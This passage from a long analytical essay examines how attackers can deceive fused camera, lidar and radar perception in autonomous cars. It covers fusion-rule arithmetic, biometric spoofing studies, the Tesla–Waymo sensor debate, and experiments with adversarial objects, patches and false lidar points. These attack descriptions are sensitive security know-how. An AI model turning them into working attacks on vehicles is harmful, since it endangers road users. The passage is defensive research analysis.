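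To tailor sensors to attacks, engineers need to know how each sensor performs against each type of attack. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for hostile activity. They use the same covariance equation, with possible attacks in place of road situations, and recommend measuring detectors by category of attack. An overall average depends on the mix of attacks, and the attackers control that mix. A car with the following invented miss rates shows how misleading the average can be:

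| Type of attack | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| False laser signal | 1% | 80% | 0.8% |
| Specially shaped object | 90% | 90% | 81% |

If the three types are equally common, each sensor misses 57% of attacks and, by the product rule, both should miss 32%. In fact both miss about 28%, so the covariance is negative and the pair seems to perform better than two independent sensors would. But an attacker who knows the table will use the shaped object instead of using the three types equally often.

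The last column assumes that the misses are independent within each type. Littlewood and Strigini also show, without this assumption, that the two sensors can't both miss an attack more often than the better sensor misses it. For the patch and the laser signal, that limit is 1%, so the car maker can claim strong protection against both without knowing how the sensors' misses are correlated. For the shaped object, the limit is 90%, which is too high to support a useful claim of protection.

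### Thirteen servers and several kinds of attack

Littlewood and Strigini also discuss the root name servers, which sit at the top of the directory that converts internet names into numerical addresses. The 13 servers were at widely separated sites, and the service was meant to survive as long as one was working. Fires and floods at different sites are nearly independent, so such accidents have a negligible chance of disabling all 13.

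Having 13 servers multiplies the work for some attackers but adds almost nothing for others. Physically destroying all of them, or guessing a separate, well-chosen password for each, takes close to 13 times the effort of attacking one. But an attacker who has taken over computers around the internet can flood all the servers with traffic with little extra effort, and an attacker who discovers a defect shared by every server can enter all of them nearly as easily as one.

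Extra servers can even create a weakness. If an attacker can corrupt the whole service by quietly altering data on any one server, each additional server gives him another way in. If he has a 1% chance of breaking into any given server, and his attempts are independent, he has about a 12% chance of breaking into at least one of 13.

Adding sensors can likewise make an attack harder, make little difference, or make it easier. An attacker who has to deceive the camera and the lidar by separate means has more work, as with separate passwords. A shape that misleads both is like the shared defect. If a fusion rule lets one deceived sensor override the rest, adding a lidar to a camera-only car gives the attacker a second sensor to try. The number of sensors alone therefore doesn't show whether they make an attack harder.

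### When attackers cannot strike everywhere

Attackers with limited resources can make failures less correlated than accidents do. Littlewood and Strigini observe that if an enemy can't attack two distant servers at once, an attack on one makes an attack on the other less likely. The failures are then negatively correlated, which is better for the defender than independence.

Suppose an attacker can interfere with the camera or the lidar, but not both, and the sensor he attacks misses the van 90% of the time. If he attacks each sensor equally often, each misses the van in about 45% of attacks. The two almost never miss it together, because the sensor he leaves alone would have to miss it by accident. The product rule would wrongly put the rate of joint misses at about 20%. As long as the car brakes when either sensor detects something, diversity protects it very well.

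*Protection vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems* (Levitin and Hausken, 2008) analyses an attacker who spreads effort evenly over all the redundant parts or a chosen few, while the defender decides how much to spend on extra parts and how much on protecting them. Each part's vulnerability depends on the contest between the two. In a simple version of such a contest, the attacker's chance of defeating a part equals his share of the total effort both sides put into it.

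If each side spends one unit on a single sensor, the attack succeeds half the time. If the car instead has two sensors with one unit of protection each, and the attacker spends half a unit on each, he defeats each sensor with probability 1/3 and both with probability 1/9, assuming the outcomes are independent. If the defender has only one unit to divide equally between the two sensors, the attacker defeats each with probability 1/2 and both with probability 1/4. The second sensor is still worthwhile, because it halves the attacker's chance of success without the defender spending more.

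These gains exist only if attacking one sensor uses up resources the attacker needs for another. A laser aimed at the lidar, for example, can't be used against the camera at the same time. This limit doesn't apply when one shape misleads both sensors, since each of them measures the whole object. It also didn't apply to attackers who could steal computing power to flood the root servers.

### Whether probability can describe intent

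Some security specialists object that probabilities such as 81% are meaningless against a deliberate attacker. Littlewood and Strigini compare this objection to an older dispute about software. Engineers used to call software failures "systematic", because a faulty program fails every time it meets the same input in the same state, and they concluded that probability didn't apply. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this only describes how a fault causes a failure. Nobody knows in advance which inputs will arrive or which faults the program contains, so when it will fail is still uncertain.

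Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability applies to attacks too. The attacker knows what he intends but not everything about the system, while its owner knows the system better but not when or how the attack will come. Many attacks happen only once, so the probabilities have to express strength of belief instead of long-run frequencies. Littlewood and Strigini ask what people who reject probability mean when they call a system "sufficiently secure". They accept that intent changes some things, since intruders who discover a hole may exploit it intensively until somebody fixes it. They also accept that some probabilities are very hard to estimate. Vandalism by large crowds leaves plenty of data, but a one-off attack by a hostile government leaves almost none. Rough estimates still let designers compare systems and let outsiders examine an expert's assumptions.

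Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, raise a more serious objection: attackers can respond to the estimates. If experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the terrorists avoid the top two and the bottom two, the attacks ranked most likely will never happen. Attackers can also learn things the defender doesn't know. In one of their examples, plan A has a 30% chance of succeeding and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded without any defence in place. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both to 200,000.

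An attacker who can find out beforehand whether plan B will work will switch to plan A in the 40% of cases where it won't. Conventional analysis predicts plan B and recommends defending only against that, which would save an expected 540,000 lives against this attacker. Dividing the defence would save 576,000. Someone who can test roof cargo on his own car has a similar advantage over the car's manufacturer.

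Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) take the opposing view in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They hold that every probability is a degree of belief given present knowledge, for terrorists as for earthquakes, so analysts can estimate the risk under existing defences and revise the estimate when the defences change. Levine (2012) offers a way to calculate the probabilities of different attacks from a model of what the adversary wants. Revising the estimates is a reasonable way to account for attackers who react to a known change, but it doesn't help with what they have privately discovered. Ezell and colleagues concede that it is next to impossible to determine whether an adversary knows about a particular defence. Brown and Cox also keep probability in their approach. They recommend considering a set of possible attack probabilities and choosing the defence that minimises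 the largest expected loss across that set.

Their objection applies most to estimates of how often people will attack and which attack they will choose, and much less to the 81%, the chance that a particular car misses a particular object. Engineers could measure that chance by driving past the object repeatedly, because the attacker's intentions don't alter how a surface reflects laser light. A success rate for a whole type of attack is less reliable, since it also depends on who has tried it. Brown and Cox give invented records in which attack A succeeds 46% of the time and attack B only 11%. Yet B succeeds more often than A both for skilled attackers (91% to 50%) and for unskilled ones (10% to 5%). B's overall rate is lower only because unskilled attackers made nearly all the attempts at B.

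How much the 81% success rate matters to a whole fleet depends on how common attacks are. If the sensors jointly miss 25 obstacles per million encounters in ordinary traffic, attacks would have to occur in about one encounter in 32,000 to cause as many misses as accidental failures do. Attacks may well be rarer than that, and then most of the fleet's misses will still be accidental. But if someone attacks a particular car, it has an 81% chance of missing the van, however rare attacks are.

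## How many sensors an attacker must deceive

Whether an attacker has to deceive one sensor or all of them depends on the car's fusion rule and on whether the attacker wants to hide a van or fake one. The simplest fusion rules count detections. Suppose a car has n sensors and reports a van when at least k of them detect one.

To hide a real van, the attacker must leave at most k − 1 sensors detecting it. If all n would otherwise detect it, he has to deceive n − (k − 1) of them, which is n − k + 1. To create a phantom on an empty road, he needs k false detections, so he has to deceive k sensors. The two numbers add up to

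(n − k + 1) + k = n + 1

Since k cancels out, changing it makes one attack harder and the other easier by the same number of sensors.

| Number of sensors | The car reports a van if | To hide a van, deceive | To create a phantom, deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | either detects it | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | both detect it | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | any one detects it | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | at least two detect it | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | all three detect it | 1 | 3 |

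Each additional sensor lets engineers raise by one the number of sensors an attacker must deceive either to hide a real object or to create a phantom, but not both. A system needs at least three sensors for both attacks to require deceiving two, and at least five for both to require deceiving three.

Mobileye's 2017 design, with its two-out-of-three rule, is the balanced case in the table. In its later two-channel argument, Mobileye assumes that the car reacts when either channel detects something, so an attacker who deceives a single channel can make the car brake needlessly. Mobileye may reasonably accept this, because hitting a van is usually worse than braking for one that isn't there. But as Cao and colleagues point out, a car that makes an emergency stop can be hit from behind.

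The table counts the sensors an attacker must deceive, which can exceed the number of attacks needed because one specially shaped object can deceive several sensors at once. If a car brakes when either its camera or its lidar detects something, the attacker still has to deceive only one of them to make the car brake for an obstacle that isn't there, and can choose whichever is easier.

The number of sensors an attacker must deceive can also change during an attack. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which laser light blinded a camera for about three seconds. Suppose a car with three sensors normally needs two detections, but ignores a blinded camera and then accepts a detection from either of the other two. An attacker who blinds the camera then has to fake only one detection, and blinding a sensor is usually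 easier than making it detect a convincing fake van.

### When one honest sensor is enough

The car has to use the same fusion rule against every attack, without knowing which sensor is undeceived. One undeceived sensor therefore may not be able to correct the others, although people who recommend fusion as a defence often assume it can.

Suppose a system reports an object when at least k of its n sensors detect it. One undeceived sensor is guaranteed to defeat a hiding attack only if k is 1, and a phantom attack only if k equals n. With two or more sensors, no value of k guarantees both. If attackers can deceive at most one sensor, a majority vote among three stops both attacks, but this requires two undeceived sensors rather than one.

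If an attacker can convincingly deceive either of two sensors, no rule for combining their data can prevent both phantom objects and hidden ones. Suppose the camera data show a van and the lidar data show an empty road. The car would receive the same data if the van were real and someone had deceived the lidar, or if the road were empty and someone had deceived the camera. If the car reports a van, an attacker can create a phantom by deceiving only the camera, and if it reports an empty road, an attacker can hide a real van by deceiving only the lidar.

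The same argument works for any number of sensors, n. Let p be the smallest number an attacker must deceive to create a phantom van. If only p − 1 sensors show a van, the car reports nothing. It would receive the same data if the van were real and the attacker had deceived the other n − p + 1 sensors, so deceiving that many is enough to hide a van. The smallest number needed to create a phantom and the smallest number needed to hide a real van therefore add up to at most n + 1. This holds whether engineers write the fusion rule or a network learns it.

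The proof assumes that a deceived sensor's data look exactly like real data, which is often untrue. A faked van may lack a lidar shadow, or appear suddenly in the middle of the road. A car that checks for such signs, or compares the scene with earlier frames, can do better against an imperfect attack than the table indicates. It can also slow down when its sensors disagree, which makes a collision less likely even if the car can't tell which sensor is right. However, an attacker who only wants to disrupt traffic has then succeeded.

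Some cars also have a separate emergency brake that uses radar or ultrasonic sensors. If it can act on its own, it can stop the car after the main system has missed the van, unless the attacker deceives the brake's sensors too. However, Cao and colleagues cite a study in which emergency brakes in popular models failed to avoid crashes 60% of the time.

### Weights instead of votes

Many fusion systems combine scores or features instead of counting votes, so an attacker may need to deceive fewer sensors than the table indicates.

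Suppose the camera's and the lidar's networks each produce a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the car reports a van when the two scores add up to at least 1. A real van scores 0.9 on each sensor and an empty road scores 0.1. If an attacker lowers the camera's score for a real van to 0.05, the total falls to 0.95 and the car misses the van, even though the lidar's score is still 0.9. If he raises the camera's score for an empty road to 0.95, the total rises to 1.05 and the car reports a phantom van. Hiding a van and creating a phantom each require deceiving one sensor, for a total of 2, whereas the total would be 3 under any voting rule for two sensors.

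When a system adds its sensors' scores, an extreme score from one sensor can outweigh a moderate one from another. Voting prevents this because a deceived sensor contributes at most one vote, however extreme its score. Engineers can limit the effect in a sum by capping each sensor's contribution, but learned fusion may have no single weight to cap. The camera's influence can vary from scene to scene and depends on the training data. One lidar that isn't under attack may therefore fail to correct a deceived camera, as happened in the camera-only attacks by Cheng and colleagues.

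Cao and colleagues describe a choice between hard-coded fusion rules, which engineers can debug and write safety requirements into, and learned fusion, which may be more accurate. A developer who chooses the system that is more accurate in ordinary driving may therefore get one in which nobody knows how many sensors an attacker has to deceive.

### What happened with faces and fingerprints

Researchers in biometric security had earlier tested the belief that an attacker must deceive every sensor. A multimodal biometric system identifies people by more than one trait, such as face and fingerprint. For each trait, a program called a matcher scores the similarity between what the sensor records and a stored sample. The system combines the scores and accepts or rejects the person. Designers commonly believed that an impostor would have to fake every trait, but Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues write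 in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems* that designers had only an intuitive argument for this and no evidence.

Accepting an impostor is equivalent to a phantom attack, since the system reports a match that doesn't exist. If every trait had to match separately, the impostor would have to fake them all. But designers often preferred rules that combine scores, because these rules identify people more accurately.

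Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju (2009), in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, examined what happens when an impostor successfully fakes one trait. In a companion paper in Portuguese, *Uma Nova Abordagem Robusta de Fusão Biométrica*, Ling, Rodrigues and Lee (2009) tested a system that combines face and fingerprint. They set it to accept one ordinary impostor in a thousand, then simulated impostors who had a perfect fake of the real user's face but used their own fingerprints. With a standard fusion rule, the likelihood ratio, the system accepted 43% of them, even though the fingerprint matcher was working normally.

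The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a score is for the real user than for an impostor. The rule computes this ratio for each trait and multiplies the results. Suppose an impostor's fake fingerprint gets a score that is 10,000 times as probable for the real user, while his own face gets a score that is 100 times as probable for an impostor. The combined evidence then favours the real user by 100 to 1. If the system's threshold is below that, it accepts the impostor despite the wrong face.

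If the designers know the probabilities exactly, no other rule wrongly rejects fewer real users at a given rate of false acceptance. But they usually estimate the probabilities from impostors who make little effort to deceive the system and present their own face and finger, and they assume that the two scores are independent among impostors. The resulting rule is best against that kind of impostor. Because those impostors almost never produce an excellent fingerprint match, the rule treats one as overwhelming evidence of the real user.

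An impostor therefore gains most by faking the trait that is normally the most reliable. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) simulated attacks using scores from 517 people, on a system that accepted 0.1% of ordinary impostors. The system accepted 10% of impostors with a perfect fake of the face and about 70% of those with a perfect fake of the fingerprint. Akhtar and colleagues, who used the same collection of scores, explain that the face scores of real users and impostors overlapped more than the fingerprint scores did, so when an impostor fakes the fingerprint, the system has to rely on the weaker matcher.

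Akhtar and colleagues list Johnson, Tan and Schuckers (2010) among the researchers who confirmed that faking one trait can be enough to deceive a multimodal system. In another 2010 study, *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, the false acceptance rate rose sharply whether the impostor faked the face or the fingerprint. That study also notes that a system with more traits has more points to attack. Wild, Radu and colleagues (2016), in *Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing attacks*, add that the impostor can choose whichever trait is easiest to fake.

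### Replies and better fusion rules

The main objection to these experiments is that researchers simulated perfect fakes instead of making real ones. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, tested this assumption against measurements of real fakes. They found that fakes seldom scored as well as the real trait and that scores varied with the technique and material. Using a model, they estimated that the average fake in two newer collections, one of faces and one of fingerprints, scored only about a third of the way from an ordinary impostor's score to the real user's. They conclude that the earlier studies overestimated the danger.

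The objection lowers the figures of 43% and 70%, but it doesn't show that an impostor must fake every trait. Even an imperfect fake can defeat a rule that gives one trait too much weight. Akhtar and colleagues also simulated imperfect fakes, and one system that normally accepted 1% of impostors accepted more than 50% once the fingerprint scores had moved just 15% of the way towards the real user's. Their model and matchers differ from Biggio's, so this 15% isn't directly comparable with the third of the way in Biggio's study.

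A second trait can still help. *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) simulated fakes of varying quality against sum, product and Bayesian fusion rules. Combined systems became considerably more vulnerable under attack, but they were generally, though not always, more robust than single matchers.

Designers can reduce this weakness by planning for fakes. Ling and colleagues modified the likelihood ratio to allow for a 1% chance that an impostor tries to fake something, and for the difficulty of faking each trait. This cut the acceptance rate for impostors with a perfect fake of the face from 43% to 4.3%. A fuzzy logic rule that also accounted for each trait's difficulty cut it to 4.7%. However, 4.3% is still 43 times the rate for ordinary impostors, and the researchers set the difficulty values by hand from their own experience.

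A stricter rule accepts a person only if their lowest score is above the threshold. Biggio and colleagues note that this minimum rule is equivalent to requiring every matcher to accept the person. An impostor must then deceive every matcher, as originally believed, unless their own face or finger can pass one. But one bad reading is enough to reject a real user. If each of two matchers wrongly rejects 2% of real users, the system may reject up to 4% of them. Anyone who can interfere with one sensor can also lock the real user out, just as someone who deceives one sensor can hide a van from a car that needs both to detect it.

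Wild and colleagues tried to combine the accuracy of a sum with some of the robustness of a vote. Their method finds the median of the scores, discards scores that lie too far from it and averages the rest. A single faked fingerprint among several readings therefore has little effect. The method depends on most readings being genuine. With only two scores, it can't identify the fake, because the median is halfway between them. A car with one camera channel and one lidar channel has the same problem.

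Fusion rules also can't protect against every kind of attack. Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues tested indirect attacks, which target a system's internal parts instead of presenting a fake trait to the sensor. Their face-and-iris system was highly vulnerable whichever fusion rule they used.

### Whether sensors that disagree make a car less safe

Designers of multimodal biometrics mostly assumed that more sensors are better. Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, disputes this for cars. In August 2025 he wrote on X that lidar and radar reduce safety because of "sensor contention", and asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" (Stocktwits). He argued that this ambiguity increases risk, and said that Tesla had turned off the radar in its cars to make them safer. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, reportedly after Musk overruled engineers who wanted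 to keep it (Electrek, 2025).

Musk's question matters because the answer determines whether the extra sensor helps. Suppose a camera and a radar disagree in 100 encounters and the camera is right in 90 of them. A camera-only car makes 10 errors. A car with both sensors that always follows the radar makes 90, so adding the radar has made the car much less safe, as Musk says. But if the car always follows the camera, it makes the same 10 errors as the camera-only car. If it can also recognise six of the ten cases in which the camera is wrong, perhaps because of thick fog, and follow the radar only in those, it makes four errors.

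Adding a sensor can't make the best possible fusion rule worse, since that rule could always ignore it. But engineers may not find the best rule, and an extra sensor has to be calibrated, synchronised and maintained. A company with a poor radar and a good camera may build a safer car by removing the radar. That is an argument against a particular radar or fusion rule, though, and removing the radar leaves the camera's errors in place while eliminating the disagreements that would have revealed some of them.

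Tesla also makes an argument unrelated to contention. Crypto News Navigator's *Waymo rejects Tesla's cameras-only approach, pushes for higher safety standards* reports that in January 2026 Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, described self-driving as an AI problem rather than a sensor problem. He reasoned that people drive with their eyes, so cars should manage with cameras. If he is right, lidar is unnecessary, but it doesn't follow that lidar is harmful.

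Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, takes the opposite view. Shortly before Musk's post, its vice president Srikanth Thirumalai had defended lidar and radar as important to safety "under all conditions" (Mathews, *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*, 2025). Musk had also claimed that contention was the reason Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways. That part of his argument failed within three months, when Waymo began offering some customers driverless freeway rides in November 2025, in cars with 29 cameras, six radars and five lidars (News Controller, *Waymo is proving Elon Musk wrong*, 2025).

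In 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, predicted that camera-only systems would improve quickly at first and then stop improving before they were safe enough to drive without a human (quoted in Slashdot, *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*). Electrek (2026) considers the results so far consistent with this, because Tesla's robotaxis crash about three times as often as human drivers even with a safety monitor on board. But Tesla and Waymo also differ in software and in where and how they operate, so comparing their crash rates can't isolate the effect of the sensors. A better test would run the same car's software with and without lidar, retraining it each time.

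Dolgov also said that the different types of sensor are "not backups to each other", since each adds something to the combined picture, though he noted that the others help if a leaf covers a camera. This matters for counting votes because the table assumes that every sensor can detect the van without help. If the radar detects only a few reflections, and the software needs the camera to interpret them, the radar doesn't have a full vote, and an attacker may have to deceive fewer sensors than the number on the car suggests.

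Musk and Waymo are arguing about ordinary safety, where sensors disagree by accident. Whether extra sensors give an attacker more opportunities is a separate question, and neither company's record in traffic is enough to answer it. Waymo cites more than 200 million driverless miles, according to ArenaEV, but those miles provide little evidence about deliberate attacks. Proof that lidar gives attackers a new target would not support Musk's claim either, because the same lidar might prevent far more accidents than attackers cause.

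The choice of fusion rule affects both questions. A developer who tunes the rule on ordinary traffic will probably give the most weight to the most reliable sensor, and the biometric experiments suggest that this can make that sensor the best one to attack. If that sensor is lidar, an attacker with a laser may be able to hide a van that a camera-only car would have detected. If the car instead brakes when either sensor detects something, a laser can make it brake for an object that isn't there, but a printed patch that could hide the van from a camera-only car no longer works, because the lidar still detects the van.

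## What experiments on fused perception have shown

Researchers have tested whether attackers can deceive fused perception, which a count of the sensors can't settle. They have attacked working driving software, sometimes with one object meant to mislead every sensor and sometimes through one sensor alone. In most tests, they take a scene recorded by a test car, digitally add the attacker's object or signal, and check whether the software still detects what is there. This is safe and easy to repeat, but the results are only as reliable as the simulation of the sensors.

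### One object against camera and lidar

Cao and colleagues wanted to refute the assumption that attackers always leave at least one sensor unattacked. They tested the perception software of two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, combining two lidar networks with two camera networks to make four versions of a fused system. They assume the attacker knows the software completely, which they consider realistic because someone could buy or rent a car and reverse-engineer it, or pick a car that runs open-source code. The attacker places a single object in the lane and waits for the car to hit it.

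Researchers altered the shapes of a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car, and added each to 100 recorded scenes in which the software had always detected the unaltered object. An attack counted as a success only if the camera network and the lidar network both missed the object, so that no hand-written fusion rule could recover it from their results. Attacks with the cone and the bench succeeded in all 100 scenes. Attacks with the toy car succeeded in 91 to 97 scenes, depending on the software version, and succeeded least often against the version with the newest networks.

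As a control, Cao and colleagues also deformed the cone at random, by about the same amount on average. The randomly deformed cones got past both sensors in only 8% of scenes. Someone who tested the software on cones battered by traffic might find a similar joint miss rate, and would have no reason to suspect that a cone with equally slight damage could escape detection every time.

They then made real objects and drove a car with a lidar around a 75-centimetre-wide cube on a quiet road. Apollo's lidar network detected an ordinary box of that size in 84 of 99 frames, and the altered cube in 1 of 108. They later lost access to the car, so they tested camera and lidar together on a model road in a laboratory, using a phone camera and a cone about a seventh of full size. The software detected the normal cone at 19 of 20 positions, but the altered cone went undetected by both sensors at 18 of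 the 20. With so few trials, the attack's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

This result doesn't prove that the two sensors' failures are linked. Each sensor missed the altered cone at at least 18 of the 20 positions, and with miss rates that high, two sensors will usually fail together even if their misses are conditionally independent.

Cao and colleagues suggested adding radar as a defence, but warned that changing an object's shape may affect radar too. Zhu and colleagues tested this in 2024 by targeting camera, lidar and radar with a single object. Khan and colleagues' survey, which lists both simulated and physical tests for that study, says such objects can interfere with all three sensors at once and get past redundancy checks. Using three types of sensor therefore does not guarantee that one of them will detect the object.

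### What the second sensor adds

Because Cao and colleagues only counted cases in which both sensors failed, their results don't show how much protection the second sensor gave. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, by James Tu and colleagues, provides a comparison that does. They attacked a detector that merges camera and lidar features inside a neural network. Again with full knowledge of the software, they designed one object to sit on the roofs of other vehicles and hide them from the detector. The same object had to work on every vehicle in a collection of recorded scenes. They used two collections: KITTI, which is public, and XENITH, which a fleet of test cars recorded in North American cities. They added the object to the recordings by computer.

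The table gives the share of cases in which the object hid the vehicle beneath it, created a phantom, or both.

| The detector uses | The attacker designed the object to mislead | Success on KITTI | Success on XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | Lidar | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| Camera and lidar | Neither (random object) | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| Camera and lidar | Lidar | 10.1% | 15.3% |
| Camera and lidar | Camera | 28.4% | 49.6% |
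| Camera and lidar | Both | 34.7% | 49.8% |

The camera was an excellent defence against an attack on lidar, cutting the success rate from about a third to 10% on KITTI and 15% on XENITH. A random object on the roof already caused errors in 8% or 9% of cases, so the attacker's efforts to mislead the lidar added only about 2.5 percentage points on KITTI and 6 on XENITH.

But the camera also gave the attacker a second sensor to target. An object designed to mislead the camera succeeded in 28% of cases on KITTI and 50% on XENITH, even though the lidar measured the same scene. Designing the object to mislead both sensors raised the success rate somewhat on KITTI and made almost no difference on XENITH. Against whichever design worked best, the fused detector was about as vulnerable as the lidar-only one on KITTI and much more vulnerable on XENITH.

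Tu and colleagues attribute the added vulnerability to image features that are easy to corrupt. Their success rates probably overstate the danger on the road, because they counted a vehicle as hidden unless the software drew a box that closely matched its true outline. Seen from above, the overlap between the box and the outline had to exceed 70% of the area that the two covered together. If the software places a box of the right size 1.2 metres too far forward on a six-metre van, the overlap is 67% and the van counts as hidden. A car that made this error about a van sixty metres ahead would still brake for it.

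The attacker's knowledge also made a large difference. When Tu and colleagues designed an object on one collection and tried it on the other, it succeeded in only 17% or 18% of cases, roughly twice the rate of a random object. Cao and colleagues found a smaller drop, with a toy car designed for one of their four versions fooling the others about 75% of the time, but some of those versions shared a camera or lidar network. An attacker who has to guess which software a car runs could do slightly or much worse than in either study's main results, depending on how closely his guess resembles the real system.

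### Defences that helped

Tu and colleagues reduced the attack's success rate on XENITH from 49.8% to 15.0% by adversarial training, in which engineers repeatedly generate attacks and train the network to give the right answer despite them. Adding feature denoising, which smooths out disturbances inside the part of the network that processes images, lowered the rate to 10.8%. That is close to the 9.2% that a random object achieved against the undefended detector. Average precision on ordinary scenes, a standard score that reflects both missed objects and false detections, fell only from 84.6% to 84.0%. Compressing the camera images, a common defence against digital tampering, had no useful effect.

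Adversarial training helped mostly against attacks that hide vehicles, whose success rate fell from 43.2% to 3.6%, while phantoms fell only from 11.8% to 7.5%. The training doesn't correct the errors in matching camera pixels to lidar points that cause some of the phantoms. Tu and colleagues also caution that adversarial training protects against the type of attack used in training and may not work against others.

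Cao and colleagues had less success. Their best adjustment to the sensor data, a smoothing filter, cut the altered cone's success rate to 66% without making the software miss normal cones. Retraining a camera network on altered objects cut the rate to 69% for the bench. They didn't redesign the attack to get around the filter, and they note that adaptive attackers have defeated every filter of this kind that was tested. Such filters may therefore help less in practice than in these tests.

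The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the detectors, objects and criteria for success all differ. But in Tu's experiment, the most effective defence made one sensor's processing more robust without adding another sensor. If the camera is the weak point of a fused system, a company may gain more from strengthening the camera's network than from buying a radar.

### Attacks on one sensor of a fused system

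*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton et al., 2021) describes an attack on lidar alone that can succeed even when the car also checks its camera. The attack defeated eight different perception algorithms. The attacker adds a small number of false lidar points along the line of sight to a real object, such as a van, but at the wrong distance. A camera picture contains no distances, so the van could be anywhere in a region, called a frustum, that widens as it gets farther from the lens. The false points are also inside the frustum, so the camera's detection of the van seems to confirm them.

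The attacker needs no knowledge of the perception software. Hallyburton and colleagues tried the attack on three lidar-only designs and five models that fuse camera and lidar, and it worked against every type. Some of the fusion models merge features, while others combine the two sensors only when they track objects over time.

In this attack, the camera correctly detects a van in that direction. The attacker has falsified only the distance, so the camera's detection doesn't contradict the false lidar points. Complementary sensors give a car more information than duplicate ones, but when only one sensor measures a quantity well, the car has no good way to check that measurement. A second lidar might contradict the false distance, as might a camera channel that estimates distance independently and accurately, as Mobileye's design requires of its cameras.

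Cheng and colleagues attacked the camera instead, because it is the less important sensor in most camera-lidar detectors and because a printed patch is cheaper than laser equipment. They tested six fusion models and one camera-only model, mostly on nuScenes, another public collection of recorded drives. They designed each patch with access to the model it was meant to deceive, and report that every model was vulnerable to a patch on the target object itself. They say that tests in a driving simulator and with physical patches confirm that the attack is practical.

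The average detection score fell from 0.728 to 0.156. A car reports an object if its score is above some threshold, so the attack's success rate depends on how many objects' scores fell below that threshold, which can't be calculated from the average.

The damage spread further in some models than in others. Some were sensitive to tampering only in the image area around an object. Others were sensitive across the whole scene, and a patch on the road or a wall could hide nearby vehicles and pedestrians. For two of the models, such a patch cut average precision from 0.824 to 0.353. When Cheng and colleagues put a conventional patch on the road in one test scene, one leading fusion model failed to detect nearby objects and another was unaffected. Both models received the same sensor data, so the difference came from how they processed and combined it.

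These studies measured success rates against the software of their time. Apollo 5.5 was the latest version when Cao and colleagues tested it, and developers have since replaced many of its networks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026), Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested five models that combine a different pair of sensors, camera and radar. Two of the models detect objects and three estimate distances. The attacker doesn't know how the model works inside, and degrades either the camera images or the radar data, never both. Zhou and colleagues applied eight camera attacks, including several kinds of blur and the distortion from an extra lens, and three radar attacks to recorded scenes from nuScenes.

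Even moderate degradation of the camera images caused severe errors in both tasks. Corrupting the radar data did much less harm, especially to object detection. Zhou and colleagues explain that the models depend heavily on detailed camera features, and that they filter the sparse radar data and weight it by how reliable it appears.

If a model hardly uses its radar, false radar data can't do much damage, but correct radar data can't help much when the camera fails. Heavy reliance on the camera could therefore explain both results, so they don't show that radar is the safer sensor. A car with such a model has two types of sensor but, for some purposes, little more protection than a car with one.

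Zhou and colleagues used blur, which is cruder than a patch designed for a particular network and can occur by accident, since dirt on a lens has much the same effect. Their results therefore suggest that a careful attacker could do at least as much harm through the camera. They did not repeat the earlier attacks, so their results don't show how often the altered cone or the roof object would succeed now.

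### Evidence that fusion stops attacks

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, and concluded that fusion is a serious obstacle to attacks designed for a single sensor. They also cite benchmark tests in which fused systems withstood attacks on one sensor better than single-sensor systems did. Tu's lidar results and the fusion model unaffected by the road patch are clear examples.

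Researchers have rarely tested attacks against fused perception. Zhang's survey includes 59 attacks on object detection or on localization, the process by which a vehicle works out its own position, of which researchers had evaluated only four under fusion. Success against a lone camera or lidar does not show whether the other 55 would work against a fused system. They might fail, as Zhang and colleagues have good reason to expect, or their designers might be able to adapt them, as Hallyburton and colleagues did by placing false lidar points where the camera would seem to confirm them.

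Khan and colleagues found seven studies of fusion among 48. Two of the seven involve false satellite positioning signals, which mislead a car about where it is, not what is in front of it. The other five, by Cao, Tu, Zhu, Hallyburton and Cheng, are the survey's only evidence on attacks against fused object detection. Three of the seven studies interfere with only one sensor.

Only 15 of the 48 studies include tests in the real world, and fewer cover a range of weather. Khan and colleagues say this is because an experiment on several sensors needs expensive equipment and people who understand signal processing, machine learning and car engineering. They add that existing simulators don't reproduce attacks on sensors realistically, and that few academics have access to the fusion software in commercial cars. Successful attacks on fusion may therefore be rare partly because few researchers have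 attempted them.

The same obstacles count in favour of sensor diversity, because an attacker without a university laboratory would face many of them too. He doesn't have to satisfy reviewers or test in every kind of weather, but he must affect a real car whose fusion software he may know nothing about. Many would-be attackers probably couldn't carry out the attacks that researchers find hardest to study.

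The surveys are consistent with the attack experiments. Zhang and colleagues say that fusion hampers attacks designed without accounting for it, and the experiments show that some attacks designed with fusion in mind can defeat it.

### From a missed object to a crash

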